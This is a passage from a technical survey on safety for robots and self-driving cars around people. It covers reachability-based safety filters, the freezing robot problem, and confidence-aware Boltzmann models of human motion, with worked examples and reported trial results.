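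*Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) gives a similar example, where adding a human-driven car behind the robot can leave the robot with no safe strategy. To address this, the paper proposes a more structured model of some of the drivers. Wang and colleagues instead check each car separately, so their computed sets do not capture this danger, just as the pairwise checks did not in the corridor.

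### Forward and backward computation on the same case

Now let the gap be 10 metres, with no closing speed and the same limits of 6 and 8 metres per second squared. If the robot holds its speed, a human who accelerates towards it covers the gap in

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10}{6}} \approx 1.8 \text{ seconds}.$$

So a planner that must avoid the human's forward reachable set has to reject any plan that holds speed for longer than that.

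Under the backward computation, the robot can hold its speed now. The state is safe over any horizon because the closing speed is zero and the robot can accelerate harder than the human. The robot can hold its speed indefinitely if the human never charges. If the human charges at full acceleration, the safety filter takes over after 0.9 seconds, when the gap is 7.5 metres and the closing speed is 5.5 metres per second. The robot's full acceleration is then just enough to get away.

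A cruder test checks whether the forward reachable sets of the two vehicles overlap. Leung and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is equivalent to a game in which both agents try to collide, with a minimum over $u_R$ as well as $u_H$. If the robot can also accelerate towards the human at 8 metres per second squared, the two sets meet after 1.2 seconds. The state is then classed as unsafe partly because the robot might try to hit the human.

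Frequent replanning recovers much of what the forward method loses. A robot that plans to hold its speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerate away would stay outside the human's forward set permanently. If it replans every 0.1 seconds, it can adopt the same plan again each time and keep holding its speed unless the human rushes toward it. This works because the same escape succeeds whatever the human does.

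Sometimes no single planned path is safe against everything the person might do, even though the robot could stay safe by reacting. Suppose a robot and a person are at opposite points of a 20-metre corridor that forms a closed loop, and both can move at 1 metre per second. The robot can stay safe forever by copying the person's direction and speed. But after 10 seconds the person's forward reachable set covers the whole loop, so a planner that looks that far ahead must reject every path. Here all of the conservatism comes from ignoring the robot's later reactions, and replanning would not make any 10-second plan acceptable.

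### Swapping lanes with a careless driver

Leung and colleagues used this difference to argue for backward sets. They argued that because the computation allows the robot to react at any time, the sets are not overly conservative even over long horizons, and a filter that uses them intervenes only when necessary.

They tested such a filter on X1, a full-size experimental car weighing nearly two tonnes. X1 and a human-driven car started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as cars do where traffic joins and leaves a motorway. To keep the trials safe, the human drove either a virtual car with a joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. The virtual trials averaged about 8 metres per second, and the human's car could swerve blindly towards X1. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling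 and colleagues, 2018) reported the first trials, and the longer paper added a wall and measurements of the trade-off between safety and efficiency.

Of the three controllers compared, one only tracked the planned path and did not react when the human's car intruded. The switching controller dropped the plan and used the best avoiding action, which took the robot well outside its lane. The constraint-based filter, which follows the plan as closely as it can without letting $V$ fall, swerved and braked less than the switching controller.

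The team measured safety by adding up how far and for how long $V$ fell below zero. They measured efficiency by the g-forces on the car, with lower forces scoring better. The switching controller was the safest, but it braked heavily and swerved sharply. The constraint-based filter was almost as safe, and it was almost as efficient as the controller with no filter.

This is good evidence for constraining the planner instead of overriding it. It is weaker evidence that the unsafe sets suit ordinary traffic, because the drivers were trying to trigger the filter and g-force does not measure progress. The safety score also depends on the same value function as the filter, so any errors in that function affect both.

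Such errors occurred. Even with the two safety controllers, $V$ dipped below zero, which the theory rules out. It could drop from about 0.5 metres to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. Leung and colleagues mainly blamed the robot model, which assumed that X1 could steer instantly. Its steering actually took about two seconds to go from one extreme to the other. In the braking example, a lag of this kind raises the unsafe gap from 25 metres to about 48 if the robot needs one second to build up to full acceleration and the human needs none.

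The model was also too pessimistic because it allowed the human's car to change the curvature of its path instantly. A larger safety buffer would not have solved the problem, because the cars started with a value of only about 0.5. A buffer above that would have pushed the robot out of its lane at the start and prevented the swap even with a careful driver.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the conservatism hurt performance in denser traffic, using a simulated motorway with 100 other cars. These cars followed standard traffic models and were not hostile. One version of the robot's planner was rewarded for speed, and a second was also rewarded for keeping $V$ high. Each combination ran for 20 episodes of 30 seconds, with these results for the constraint-based filter.

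| Planner | Filter | Mean speed | Time with at least 3 s to collision | Time filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | None | 28.1 m/s | 50% | 0% |
| Speed only | Constraint-based | 21.0 m/s | 99.9% | 63% |
| Speed and $V$ | None | 22.6 m/s | 96% | 0% |
| Speed and $V$ | Constraint-based | 22.0 m/s | 99.9% | 18% |

The filter reduced the reckless planner's speed by a quarter. With the second planner it intervened less than a third as often, although the unsafe sets were the same. How often a filter intervenes therefore depends on the planner as well as on the worst-case assumption. The sets looked only three seconds ahead and covered one pair of cars at a time, so these figures don't measure how much a full guarantee would restrict a planner.

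### Why the same sets can seem both reasonable and unusable

Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) accepted in *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* that backward sets are less conservative than forward ones, but still called them "impractical" for self-driving cars. They replayed real roundabout encounters that had all ended safely and found that every one entered the full unsafe set.

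The two groups made different comparisons. Leung and colleagues compared backward sets with forward sets. They are right about that comparison, and a stronger claim also holds. If the model is accurate, the robot cannot escape a worst-case human from any state in the backward set, so any smaller set would lose the guarantee. Tian and colleagues compared the sets with what drivers actually do, and drivers constantly put themselves where another driver could hit them on purpose.

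Suppose a robot car and an oncoming car will pass 1.5 metres apart on a two-way road, with a barrier on the robot's other side. If the other driver swerves towards the robot with a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, their car crosses that gap in 0.7 seconds, and the robot has no room to move away. The state just before they pass is therefore unsafe under the worst-case definition, but drivers go through it every day because they trust each other to stay in lane. The lane-swapping trials tested only one other car at a time, and the robot could leave the road except in the wall tests.

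Leung and colleagues doubted that absolute safety is realistic on a crowded road. They suggested using $V$ inside the unsafe set as a cost, with a failure function that also reflects how severe a crash would be. The robot would then prefer a slow or glancing collision to a fast one when it could not be sure of avoiding both.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also get stuck when its model doesn't include a hostile human. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. In a complex enough environment, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

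The obvious suspect is uncertainty. If a robot predicts each person's position with a region that grows over time, the regions soon overlap and block the way. Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person more precisely. Trautman and Krause argued that this would not cure the problem, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gave the argument in full. Let $f_R$ be the robot's path, $f_1,\dots,f_n$ the paths of $n$ people and $z$ the observations so far. The planner minimises the expected cost

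$$J(f_R) = \int c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_1,\dots,f_n \mid z)\; df_1\cdots df_n,$$

where $c$ adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for collisions. Perfect prediction reduces the probability distribution $p$ to a single known path for each person. The robot must then find a route through whatever space those paths leave. As more people enter a room of fixed size, less space remains and the cheapest route becomes more expensive, until none is acceptable. Uncertainty makes matters worse by spreading each person over more of the floor, but removing it does not create a route.

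Because $f_R$ does not appear in $p$, the predictions are perfect only for people who ignore the robot. When several pedestrians walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, it may predict their paths almost exactly and decide it must go all the way round them. But they would probably step apart to let it through, and a prediction that included their response would show the opening.

Trautman addressed this by predicting the paths of the robot and the people jointly, giving low probability to combinations that come too close together. He tested the method over 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. A noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people who were passing between one another.

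Trautman and Patel (2020) report in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* that other groups have since reproduced the problem, and models of interaction had become common by 2017. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the conclusion that perfect individual prediction is not enough. But assuming cooperation can also be unsafe. Trautman and Patel found that one cooperative planner had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17 percent of runs on recorded pedestrian data. They attributed the difference to simulated people giving way too readily.

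The problem also arises outside dense crowds. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) describe a robot and a pedestrian who meet at a doorway wide enough for both. The robot expects the pedestrian to walk straight through the middle, so it dodges unnecessarily. Sun et al. argue that the robot must also predict how a person's willingness to make room changes during the encounter, though they support this with only a single illustrative case.

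A frozen robot and an empty safe set are different failures, and either can occur without the other. A robot freezes when its planner finds no acceptable way forward, even though standing still or backing away may be safe. An empty safe set means that a worst-case human could force a collision from every state, even if the robot stops or flees. A fast robot on an open floor can freeze in front of a line of slow walkers although it is in no danger. The planner for the slow quadcopter in the earlier example can easily find a path around one person's predicted route, even when no position in the room is safe against a pursuer.

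The different sources of conservatism also need different remedies. Narrowing the bounds on each person's actions can restore a safe set that the worst-case assumption had emptied, but it cannot open a path through a line of people who the robot predicts will keep walking side by side.

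## How can a robot estimate how far to trust its model of a person?

To narrow the bounds on a person's actions, a robot needs a model that ranks those actions by likelihood. It also has to detect when the person stops behaving as the model predicts. In a 2018 quadcopter study, Fisac and colleagues did both with a single extra number that the robot estimated as it flew.

### The noisily rational model

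The model assumes that people usually do what serves their purpose, but not always. Each action $u_H$ gets a score $Q$ for how well it serves the person's goal $\theta$. The probability of an action then grows exponentially with its score:

$$P(u_H \mid x_H;\beta,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x_H,u_H;\theta)}}{\sum_{u} e^{\beta Q(x_H,u;\theta)}}.$$

Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution. Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), traces its use for human choices to econometrics and mathematical psychology.

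For a person walking to a known spot, Fisac and colleagues scored a step by the total distance it commits the person to, which is the step itself plus the straight line from there to the goal:

$$Q(x_H,u_H;\theta) = -\lVert u_H\rVert - \lVert x_H + u_H - \theta\rVert.$$

Only differences in $Q$ matter, because any term common to all actions cancels in the fraction. If the goal is far away, a one-metre step towards it wastes no distance, a step sideways wastes about one metre, and a step back wastes two. The three actions therefore score 0, about −1 and −2 relative to the best.

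The number $\beta$ sets how much more probability the model assigns to better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the three steps are equally likely. At $\beta = 3$ their probabilities are 95 percent, 4.7 percent and 0.24 percent, and as $\beta$ grows further the probability of the best action approaches 100 percent.

### Confidence in the model, not the person's rationality

Researchers traditionally called $\beta$ the rationality coefficient and took a low value to mean that the person was erratic. Fisac and colleagues argued that the model is usually at fault. Someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks like wasted effort if the robot's map doesn't include the spill. They treated $\beta$ as *model confidence*, a measure of how well the model currently predicts the person.

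This reinterpretation leaves the formula unchanged, but it means the robot has to keep estimating $\beta$, because a model's fit can worsen sharply within a step and recover a few seconds later. If $\beta$ described a person's character, engineers could measure it once from recorded data and leave it fixed.

Other researchers still use the same mathematics to describe the person. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) models how a pedestrian guesses where a robot is going. Its parameter $\lambda$, which corresponds to $1/\beta$, represents the pedestrian's inattention, for example while texting. A high $\lambda$ means the pedestrian has not worked out the robot's intention, whereas a low $\beta$ in the quadcopter study means the robot has not worked out the pedestrian's.

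### Updating the estimate

The robot doesn't settle on one value of $\beta$. It keeps a *belief* $b(\beta)$, a probability for each of several candidate values. After each measurement it works out which action would have taken the person from the previous position to the present one, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u_H\mid x_H;\beta,\theta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u_H\mid x_H;\beta',\theta)\,b(\beta')}.$$

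Suppose $\beta$ is either 0 or 3, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. The person takes two steps towards the goal and then two sideways. The last three columns average the predictions under the two values, weighted by the robot's belief in each.

| Latest step | Probability that $\beta = 3$ | Next step towards goal | Next step sideways | Next step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
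| Towards goal | 0.74 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Towards goal | 0.89 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Sideways | 0.54 | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| Sideways | 0.14 | 42% | 29% | 29% |

A step towards the goal has a probability of 95 percent if $\beta = 3$ and 33 percent if $\beta = 0$, so it multiplies the odds of $\beta = 3$ by 2.85. A sideways step divides them by about 7. Confidence therefore falls faster than it rises, and a single step back would cut it from 0.89 to 0.05. But the robot can detect a change in the person's behaviour only after it happens, and its confidence is highest until then.

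Bayes' rule alone would also make the robot slow to react after a long stretch of good predictions. After 20 steps towards the goal, the odds in favour of $\beta = 3$ are about a billion to one, and it takes 11 sideways steps to bring its probability below a half. Fisac and colleagues avoided this by treating $\beta$ as the hidden state of a *hidden Markov model*, which means that its true value may change between measurements. Bajcsy gives an explicit rule. Before each update, the robot mixes a small share $\varepsilon$ of its initial belief $b_0$ back in:

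$$b(\beta) \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon)\,b(\beta) + \varepsilon\, b_0(\beta).$$

Old evidence then fades. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, two sideways steps after the same 20 good ones are enough to cut the probability of $\beta = 3$ to 0.32. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the robot react faster but also keeps it from ever becoming very confident. (A few passages in the thesis reverse the effects of $\varepsilon$ and of a poor fit on $\beta$, but its equations imply the directions given here.)

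The robot has to repeat this calculation many times a second, so the list of candidates must be short. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of $\beta$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and Bajcsy reports that five are enough to improve on a fixed value.

Designers must also match those values to the length of a step. If the robot observes the same four-metre walk in 10-centimetre steps, the scores become 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and at $\beta = 3$ a sideways step has a probability of 32 percent, close to the 33 percent of random choice. Without forgetting, the robot would end the walk assigning $\beta = 3$ a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.14. A value of $\beta$ means little without its scoring function and time step, so values from different studies aren't comparable.

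### When the goal is also unknown

A robot rarely knows where a person is going. If there are a few plausible goals, the robot can keep a joint belief $b(\beta,\theta)$ over the confidence $\beta$ and the goal $\theta$, and update it with the same rule.

Suppose the person in the example might also be heading for a second distant goal, off to the side, and the robot initially considers both goals equally likely. After two steps towards the first goal and two towards the second, the probability of $\beta = 3$ is 0.13, about as low as before. Three more steps towards the second goal raise it to 0.58, because the recent movement now fits a purposeful walk to that goal well. If the robot didn't know about the second goal, the same steps would reduce its confidence to almost nothing.

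A joint belief helps the robot distinguish a person who has changed destination from one whose motion the model can't explain. Computing it becomes too slow with many parameters, so Fisac and colleagues suggest using a single running estimate for some of them, as they did for walking speed. The robot can then also use a drop in $\beta$ as a sign that it should estimate those parameters again.

### From belief to predicted positions

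To predict further ahead, the robot applies the action probabilities repeatedly. It starts from the person's current position, spreads the probability over the positions one step away, and then spreads it again from each of those. It does this for every candidate $\beta$ and averages the results, weighting each by its belief in that $\beta$. A high $\beta$ concentrates the probability in a narrow band towards the goal, and a low one spreads it widely.

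The planner then rejects any point where the probability of a collision exceeds 1 percent, the limit used in the quadcopter study. In the four-step example, a robot certain that $\beta = 3$ could plan to use the space just behind the person, because the chance of a step back is only 0.24 percent. For a robot that initially considered both values equally likely, that chance would fall below 1 percent only after it had seen four steps towards the goal. One sideways step would then raise it above the limit again.

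### A worst-case bound for the robot's own errors

Robots also stray from their own plans. The planner modeled the quadcopter as a point that could change velocity instantly, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. To allow for the difference, Fisac and colleagues used FaSTrack, a method that Herbert, Chen and others introduced in 2017.

FaSTrack sets up a pursuit game in which the robot tries to stay close to a moving target point. Its opponents are its own planner, which moves the point in whatever way makes it hardest to follow, and the wind, which pushes the robot away from the point as much as the wind's bounds allow. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) explains that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves this game before the flight. The solution gives a *tracking error bound*,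 which is the furthest the robot can be from its planned position, and a controller that keeps it within that bound.

A simple case without wind shows where the bound comes from. The planned point moves along a line at up to $v$ and may reverse at any moment. The robot can change its velocity at a rate of up to $a$. After a reversal at full speed, the robot needs $2v/a$ seconds to match the new velocity, during which it drifts $2v^2/a$ relative to the point. If it was trailing the point by $v^2/a$ before the reversal, it ends up $v^2/a$ away on the other side, so its error never exceeds $v^2/a$. For a speed of 0.25 metres per second and an assumed acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, this is about 6 centimetres in either direction.

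The planner allows for this error by enlarging the failure set. With these numbers, the square around the person that the quadcopter must avoid grows from 30 centimetres across to 42.5. At each moment of a candidate plan, the planner adds up the probability that the person is close enough for a collision and compares the total with 1 percent. Because it checks each moment separately, it can underestimate the risk of the whole flight.

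The method therefore uses reachability to bound the robot's tracking error and probability to predict the person's motion. If the robot model and the wind limits are right, that bound holds whatever the person does. But the person is no longer a player in the reachability game, so the computation doesn't guard against all of the person's possible actions.

Even when the robot has low confidence in its model, it doesn't plan for the full worst case. Bajcsy notes that any finite $\beta$ gives some probability to every position in the person's forward reachable set, so a probability threshold of zero would make the robot avoid the whole set. With a threshold of 1 percent, the robot avoids only part of the set, and that part shrinks as the robot predicts further ahead.

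This happens because spreading the probability more widely leaves less of it in any one place. Suppose a person who walks at 1 metre per second is equally likely to be anywhere in the forward reachable set. After 2.4 seconds this set is a disc 4.8 metres across, and a square 42.5 centimetres on each side covers 1 percent of it. For any later moment, the planner would accept a path through any point in the disc. Frequent replanning reduces the danger, because the robot checks each point again as the moment approaches and the prediction narrows.

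### What the 2018 trials found

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system. They replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own goal in the same space. One version of the quadcopter updated its belief about $\beta$, a second kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.05, and a third kept it fixed at 10. For one-metre steps, a value of 0.05 makes a step away from the person's goal 90 percent as likely as a step towards it, while a value of 10 practically rules out the step away.

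The team measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long it took to arrive.

| Setting | Closest distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Known goal, coffee spill missing from the robot's map | Adaptive version stayed further away than both others | Adaptive version was faster than both |
| Two known goals, then one unknown | Similar for all three | Adaptive version was several seconds faster than both |

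Adaptation made no difference when the model was right. The team had expected the low-confidence version to be slower in that setting, but it did about as well as the others. The extra caution caused no real delay, so adaptation could save little time.

At the coffee spill, the low-confidence version, though meant to be cautious, came closer to the person than the adaptive version did. This may be because it spread probability over so many places that few exceeded the 1 percent limit.

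These results support adapting $\beta$ over fixing it at either extreme. A moderate fixed value might have done as well, but the team tested none. The recorded people could not react to the simulated quadcopter. The study is also too small to check the 1 percent limit, since even 48 flights without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of 6 percent. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person, but as a demonstration without comparisons.

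The 2018 paper claimed that trajectories would be collision-free with arbitrarily high probability. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues qualified this in the 2020 journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, saying that it holds "to a good approximation". Bajcsy's thesis, which draws on both papers, adds simulations in which a car swerves around a pothole or turns onto an unmapped access road. In both cases, the predictions spread out once the car left its expected path.

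### Confidence in learned predictors

Many self-driving systems predict other drivers with neural networks instead of a scoring function. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies online confidence estimates to one such network, Trajectron++. In one scene, the robot car has right of way and crosses a junction at 21 metres per second, and another car pulls out early. The cars around that second car stay behind their stop line, so the network predicts that it will stay there too.

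The robot's confidence in the network drops as soon as the other car moves. It then detects a possible collision 47.8 metres from the stop line and would have to brake at 4.6 metres per second squared to stop by the line. When the robot doesn't estimate confidence, it detects the possible collision only 5.83 metres from the line. It would then have to brake at 38 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can do, so it crashes despite braking as hard as it can. This is a single scene in which the network was badly wrong, so it doesn't show how often confidence estimates would help this much.

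*CERNet* (2025) takes its confidence estimate directly from a network's prediction error. In tests with the humanoid robot Reachy, the network was more likely to have recognised a movement correctly when its error was low. But an error score doesn't by itself determine how widely a person's future positions might spread, whereas $\beta$ sets that spread automatically.

### Several people, several robots

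Bajcsy and colleagues extended the 2018 method to groups. They predicted each person separately, ignoring how people influence one another, because a joint prediction becomes too expensive as the group grows. If person $i$ would collide with the robot at a given point with probability $p_i$, the chance of hitting at least one person is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i).$$

If three people each have a 0.5 percent chance of being hit, the combined risk exceeds a 1 percent limit. With ten people equally likely to be hit, each person's chance must stay below about 0.1 percent. The robots plan in a fixed order of priority, and each one avoids the planned paths of higher-priority robots, enlarged by those robots' tracking error bounds.

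The method ignores people's influence on one another, but the team expected the confidence estimates to compensate. When two people step around each other, neither walks straight to their goal, so the robot's confidence in its model falls and it gives them more room. This happened in a demonstration with two people and two quadcopters, where one quadcopter waited for a person to pass. In a simulation with ten pedestrians and five robots in an area of 25 by 20 metres, all the robots reached their goals within 98 seconds. Neither test compared the method with another controller.

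### Faster predictions in 2026

In that simulation, each prediction took about 0.15 seconds per person. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that slow predictions had forced robots in earlier demonstrations to move slowly. If a person and a robot approach each other at ordinary speeds, the distance between them shrinks by 24 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

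Their method replaces the full calculation with 8,192 random samples, or *particles*. Each particle starts with a value of $\beta$ and a goal sampled from the current belief, then takes random steps according to the Boltzmann model. A graphics processor moves all the particles at once, and the person's likely positions are where the particles are most concentrated.

On a graphics processor, a ten-step prediction for one person takes 8 milliseconds, or about 125 predictions a second. Lu and colleagues report that this is 300 times faster than a plain Python version on an ordinary processor. Compiling the program for the ordinary processor accounts for a large part of that gain, but the graphics processor is still about 29 times faster than the compiled version.

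A method can compute predictions quickly and still be less accurate further ahead. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) describes a similar method that handles 50 possible goals and predicts ten steps ahead in under 2 milliseconds. Its accuracy fell by 12 to 17 percentage points when it predicted twice as far ahead.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where people walked between randomly assigned goals. With five people, the system made 11 predictions a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a different planner, it made 45 predictions a second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second, more than four times the quadcopter's top speed in 2018.

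At first the robot was too cautious around groups, because the predictions filled most of the free floor. The team responded by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera showed standing still. This frees space, but it is riskier than just lowering the probability of fast movement. The model gives an excluded action almost no probability at any value of $\beta$, so the predictions do not account for a standing person who suddenly sets off, even when the robot's confidence is very low.

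Other choices made the planner more permissive than the one from 2018. It penalised a point only if the collision probability there reached 10 percent, and where several people's predictions overlapped, it used the largest probability instead of combining them. A point with an 8 percent chance of hitting each of two people would therefore go unpenalised, although the chance of hitting at least one of them is about 15 percent if they move independently. With five people, if the planner found no clear path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept to its previous one.

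The robot had some near misses. Lu and colleagues blamed tracking errors and mismatches between the model and reality, and suggested adding a reachability method such as FaSTrack, which the trials did not use. FaSTrack would leave room for the robot's own deviations, but it would not correct a wrong prediction of where a person will walk. The team also saw people change course in response to the robot, a reaction their model does not represent.

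## How does confidence become a smaller set of human actions?

The 2018 quadcopter planner took the person out of the reachability game and predicted their motion with probabilities. Other methods keep the reachability computation and change only the set $U_H$ from which the human may choose. A predictive model ranks the person's possible actions, a rule discards the unlikely ones, and the solver allows the human everything that remains. If the robot's current belief is $b$ and the cut-off is $\delta$, the restricted action bounds are

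$$\hat U_H(x_H,b) = \{u_H \in U_H : P(u_H \mid x_H, b) \ge \delta\}.$$

Restricting a worst-case human to fewer actions cannot increase the harm they can do, so it cannot lower the value function or enlarge the unsafe set. In the speed game with the quadcopter's figures, the unsafe radius over a two-second horizon is 1.65 metres if the person can walk at up to 1 metre per second, but 0.65 metres if the robot rules out speeds above 0.5 metres per second.

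The rule uses an action's probability only to decide whether to include it, so an action just above the cut-off counts as much as the most likely one, and any action below it is ignored. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, avoid the cut-off by carrying forward the predicted probability of each acceleration, which gives a collision risk instead of a region to avoid. Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, used several cut-offs to produce nested forward sets, each with its own probability of containing the person's path. In data from eight participants, these probabilities ranged from 0.75 to 1.

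### One stored tube for each driving mode

A driver who is turning left is unlikely to turn right a moment later. Li and colleagues used this regularity to narrow the bounds on the human's actions. They took predicted trajectories at a T-intersection and a roundabout from INTERACTION, a public dataset of recorded traffic, and converted them into 4,276 pairs of acceleration and turn rate. A clustering algorithm then grouped the pairs around six typical actions.

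| Driving mode | Typical acceleration (m/s²) | Typical turn rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | −1.5 | 0 |
| Stable | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 1.5 | 0 |
| Left turn | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right turn | 0 | −0.25 |
| Roundabout | 0 | 0.4 |

The team used the smallest rectangle around all the pairs in a mode as the human's action bounds for that mode. They then solved the game between the two cars once for each rectangle and once for the car's full physical limits. Each solution took hours because the relative motion of the cars needs five state variables, but the robot car can look up the results while driving. It predicts the other car's trajectory, classifies the predicted actions into a mode and runs a safety filter with that mode's value function.

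If a predicted action lies outside all six rectangles, the robot falls back on the worst-case tube. This protects it when the prediction is unusual, but not when the prediction is wrong. If the predictor expects a left turn and the driver goes straight, the robot keeps using the left-turn tube until the prediction changes. Li and colleagues therefore claim only a probabilistic guarantee, whose probability is the predicted trajectory's probability multiplied by the mode's. If these were 80 and 90 percent, the guarantee would hold with 72 percent probability.

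They tested the method in simulation on three pairs of paths at each location, with 10 or 20 starting positions per pair. The robot car aimed for a steady 2 metres per second. The table compares it with a robot that had no filter and with one that always used the worst-case tube. (The paper describes the counts of close approaches as trials in one place and as time steps in another.)

| Case | Within 1 m, no filter | Within 1 m, worst-case tube | Within 1 m, mode tubes | Mean deviation from path, worst-case tube | Mean deviation from path, mode tubes |
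|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 m | 3.39 m |
| Intersection 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 m | 1.78 m |
| Intersection 3 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 m | 1.45 m |
| Roundabout 1 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 2.81 m | 2.32 m |
| Roundabout 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.70 m | 2.95 m |
| Roundabout 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.36 m | 1.90 m |

The mode tubes reduced the mean deviation by 15 to 37 percent in five of the six cases but slightly increased the number of close approaches. In the remaining case, the robot car dodged an oncoming car and reached the edge of the curb's unsafe set. The curb filter then took over and pushed the car further along, until it was 16.7 metres off its path and could no longer follow the path. Li and colleagues concluded that resolving such conflicts would require a better high-level planner.

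The simulated human car followed its predicted trajectory exactly. The results therefore show how much a robot gains from narrower bounds when the prediction is right, but not how often it would crash when the prediction is wrong.

### Treating every likely action as equally possible

Pedestrian motion is harder to divide into modes than the motion of cars at a junction. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) instead limits the person's actions based on the robot's belief about where the person is going, including how that belief will change during the prediction.

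They do this by making the belief part of the state. Suppose that a person is heading for one of two goals and that the robot gives the first goal a probability $p_1$. The state is then the person's position on the floor together with $p_1$. Every step changes the position, and it also changes the belief, because the robot would apply Bayes' rule on seeing it. If the person does not switch goals, the belief evolves as

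$$\dot p_1 = \kappa\,\big(p_1^{+}(u_H) - p_1\big),$$

where $p_1^{+}$ is the probability after Bayes' rule and $\kappa$ is how often the robot observes the person. The solver computes the forward reachable set of position and belief together. At each point it allows only the actions whose probability density under the belief at that point is at least $\delta$.

In the team's running example, the person's heading varies around the direction of the goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. Suppose one goal lies 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 45 degrees to the right, and the robot gives the left goal a probability of 0.8. The heading towards the right goal then has a density of about 0.16 per radian, so it stays in the set of human actions if the cut-off is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2.

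Dropping it leaves actions that lean left. Each predicted step to the left then raises the predicted belief in the left goal, and the higher belief excludes still more of the actions on the right. Bansal and colleagues saw this drift when they started from a probability of 0.8 and used a high cut-off. With $\delta = 0.1$, the predictions spread towards both goals.

The method helps most when the person is heading for neither goal. In one simulation, the person walked straight towards a point midway between the two. A Bayesian planner, which tracked the full probability distribution, collided with them, although no single step was very surprising. With the goals 45 degrees off, a step straight ahead is only one standard deviation from the heading expected for either goal. But if the steps are independent, the average heading of nine steps has a standard deviation of just 15 degrees, so nine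 steps straight ahead are three standard deviations from the expected heading. The planner therefore assigns most of the probability to positions on the left and right by then, and treats the middle as nearly free.

The method with a cut-off tests each step separately instead of multiplying these small improbabilities together. Walking straight ahead has a density of 0.31 under either goal, which is above a cut-off of 0.2 whatever the belief, so the robot leaves the middle clear. But as the person approaches the line between the goals, the directions to the goals swing outwards. Once they are more than about 61 degrees from straight ahead, the density of walking that way falls below 0.2 and the method excludes that action.

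Bansal and colleagues repeated the scenario with a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, and a real person tracked by motion capture. The robot got round the person without avoiding everywhere the person could have walked, but this was a demonstration and the team didn't report the number of trials. The team also derived a condition under which the predicted set must contain the person, and used the same equations to compute how long a robot needs to recognise someone's true goal.

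Including the belief in the state quickly increases the computation required. A belief over two goals adds one dimension, but a belief over five values of $\beta$ adds four. With two position coordinates, the state then has six dimensions, which is about the limit for computing on a grid.

### One network for a whole family of tubes

Including the current action bounds in the state takes less computation than including the belief that determines them. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats each bound as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. Solving this enlarged problem once gives the reachable tubes for all values of the bounds.

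The speed game already has such a solution, because its formula for the value function holds for any top speed of the person. Most games have no such formula, so Borquez and colleagues approximate the value function with a neural network. They use DeepReach, a solver that Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021. The network receives a state $x$, a time $t$ and a bound $\beta$, and returns a value $V_\theta$. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce two errors at randomly chosen points:

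$$\big|V_\theta(x,0;\beta) - l(x)\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\Big|\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + H,\ \ l - V_\theta\Big\}\Big|.$$

The first term is the error at the end of the game, where the value must equal the distance function $l$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality. Training requires no solved examples, because checking the network against the equation reveals where it is wrong.

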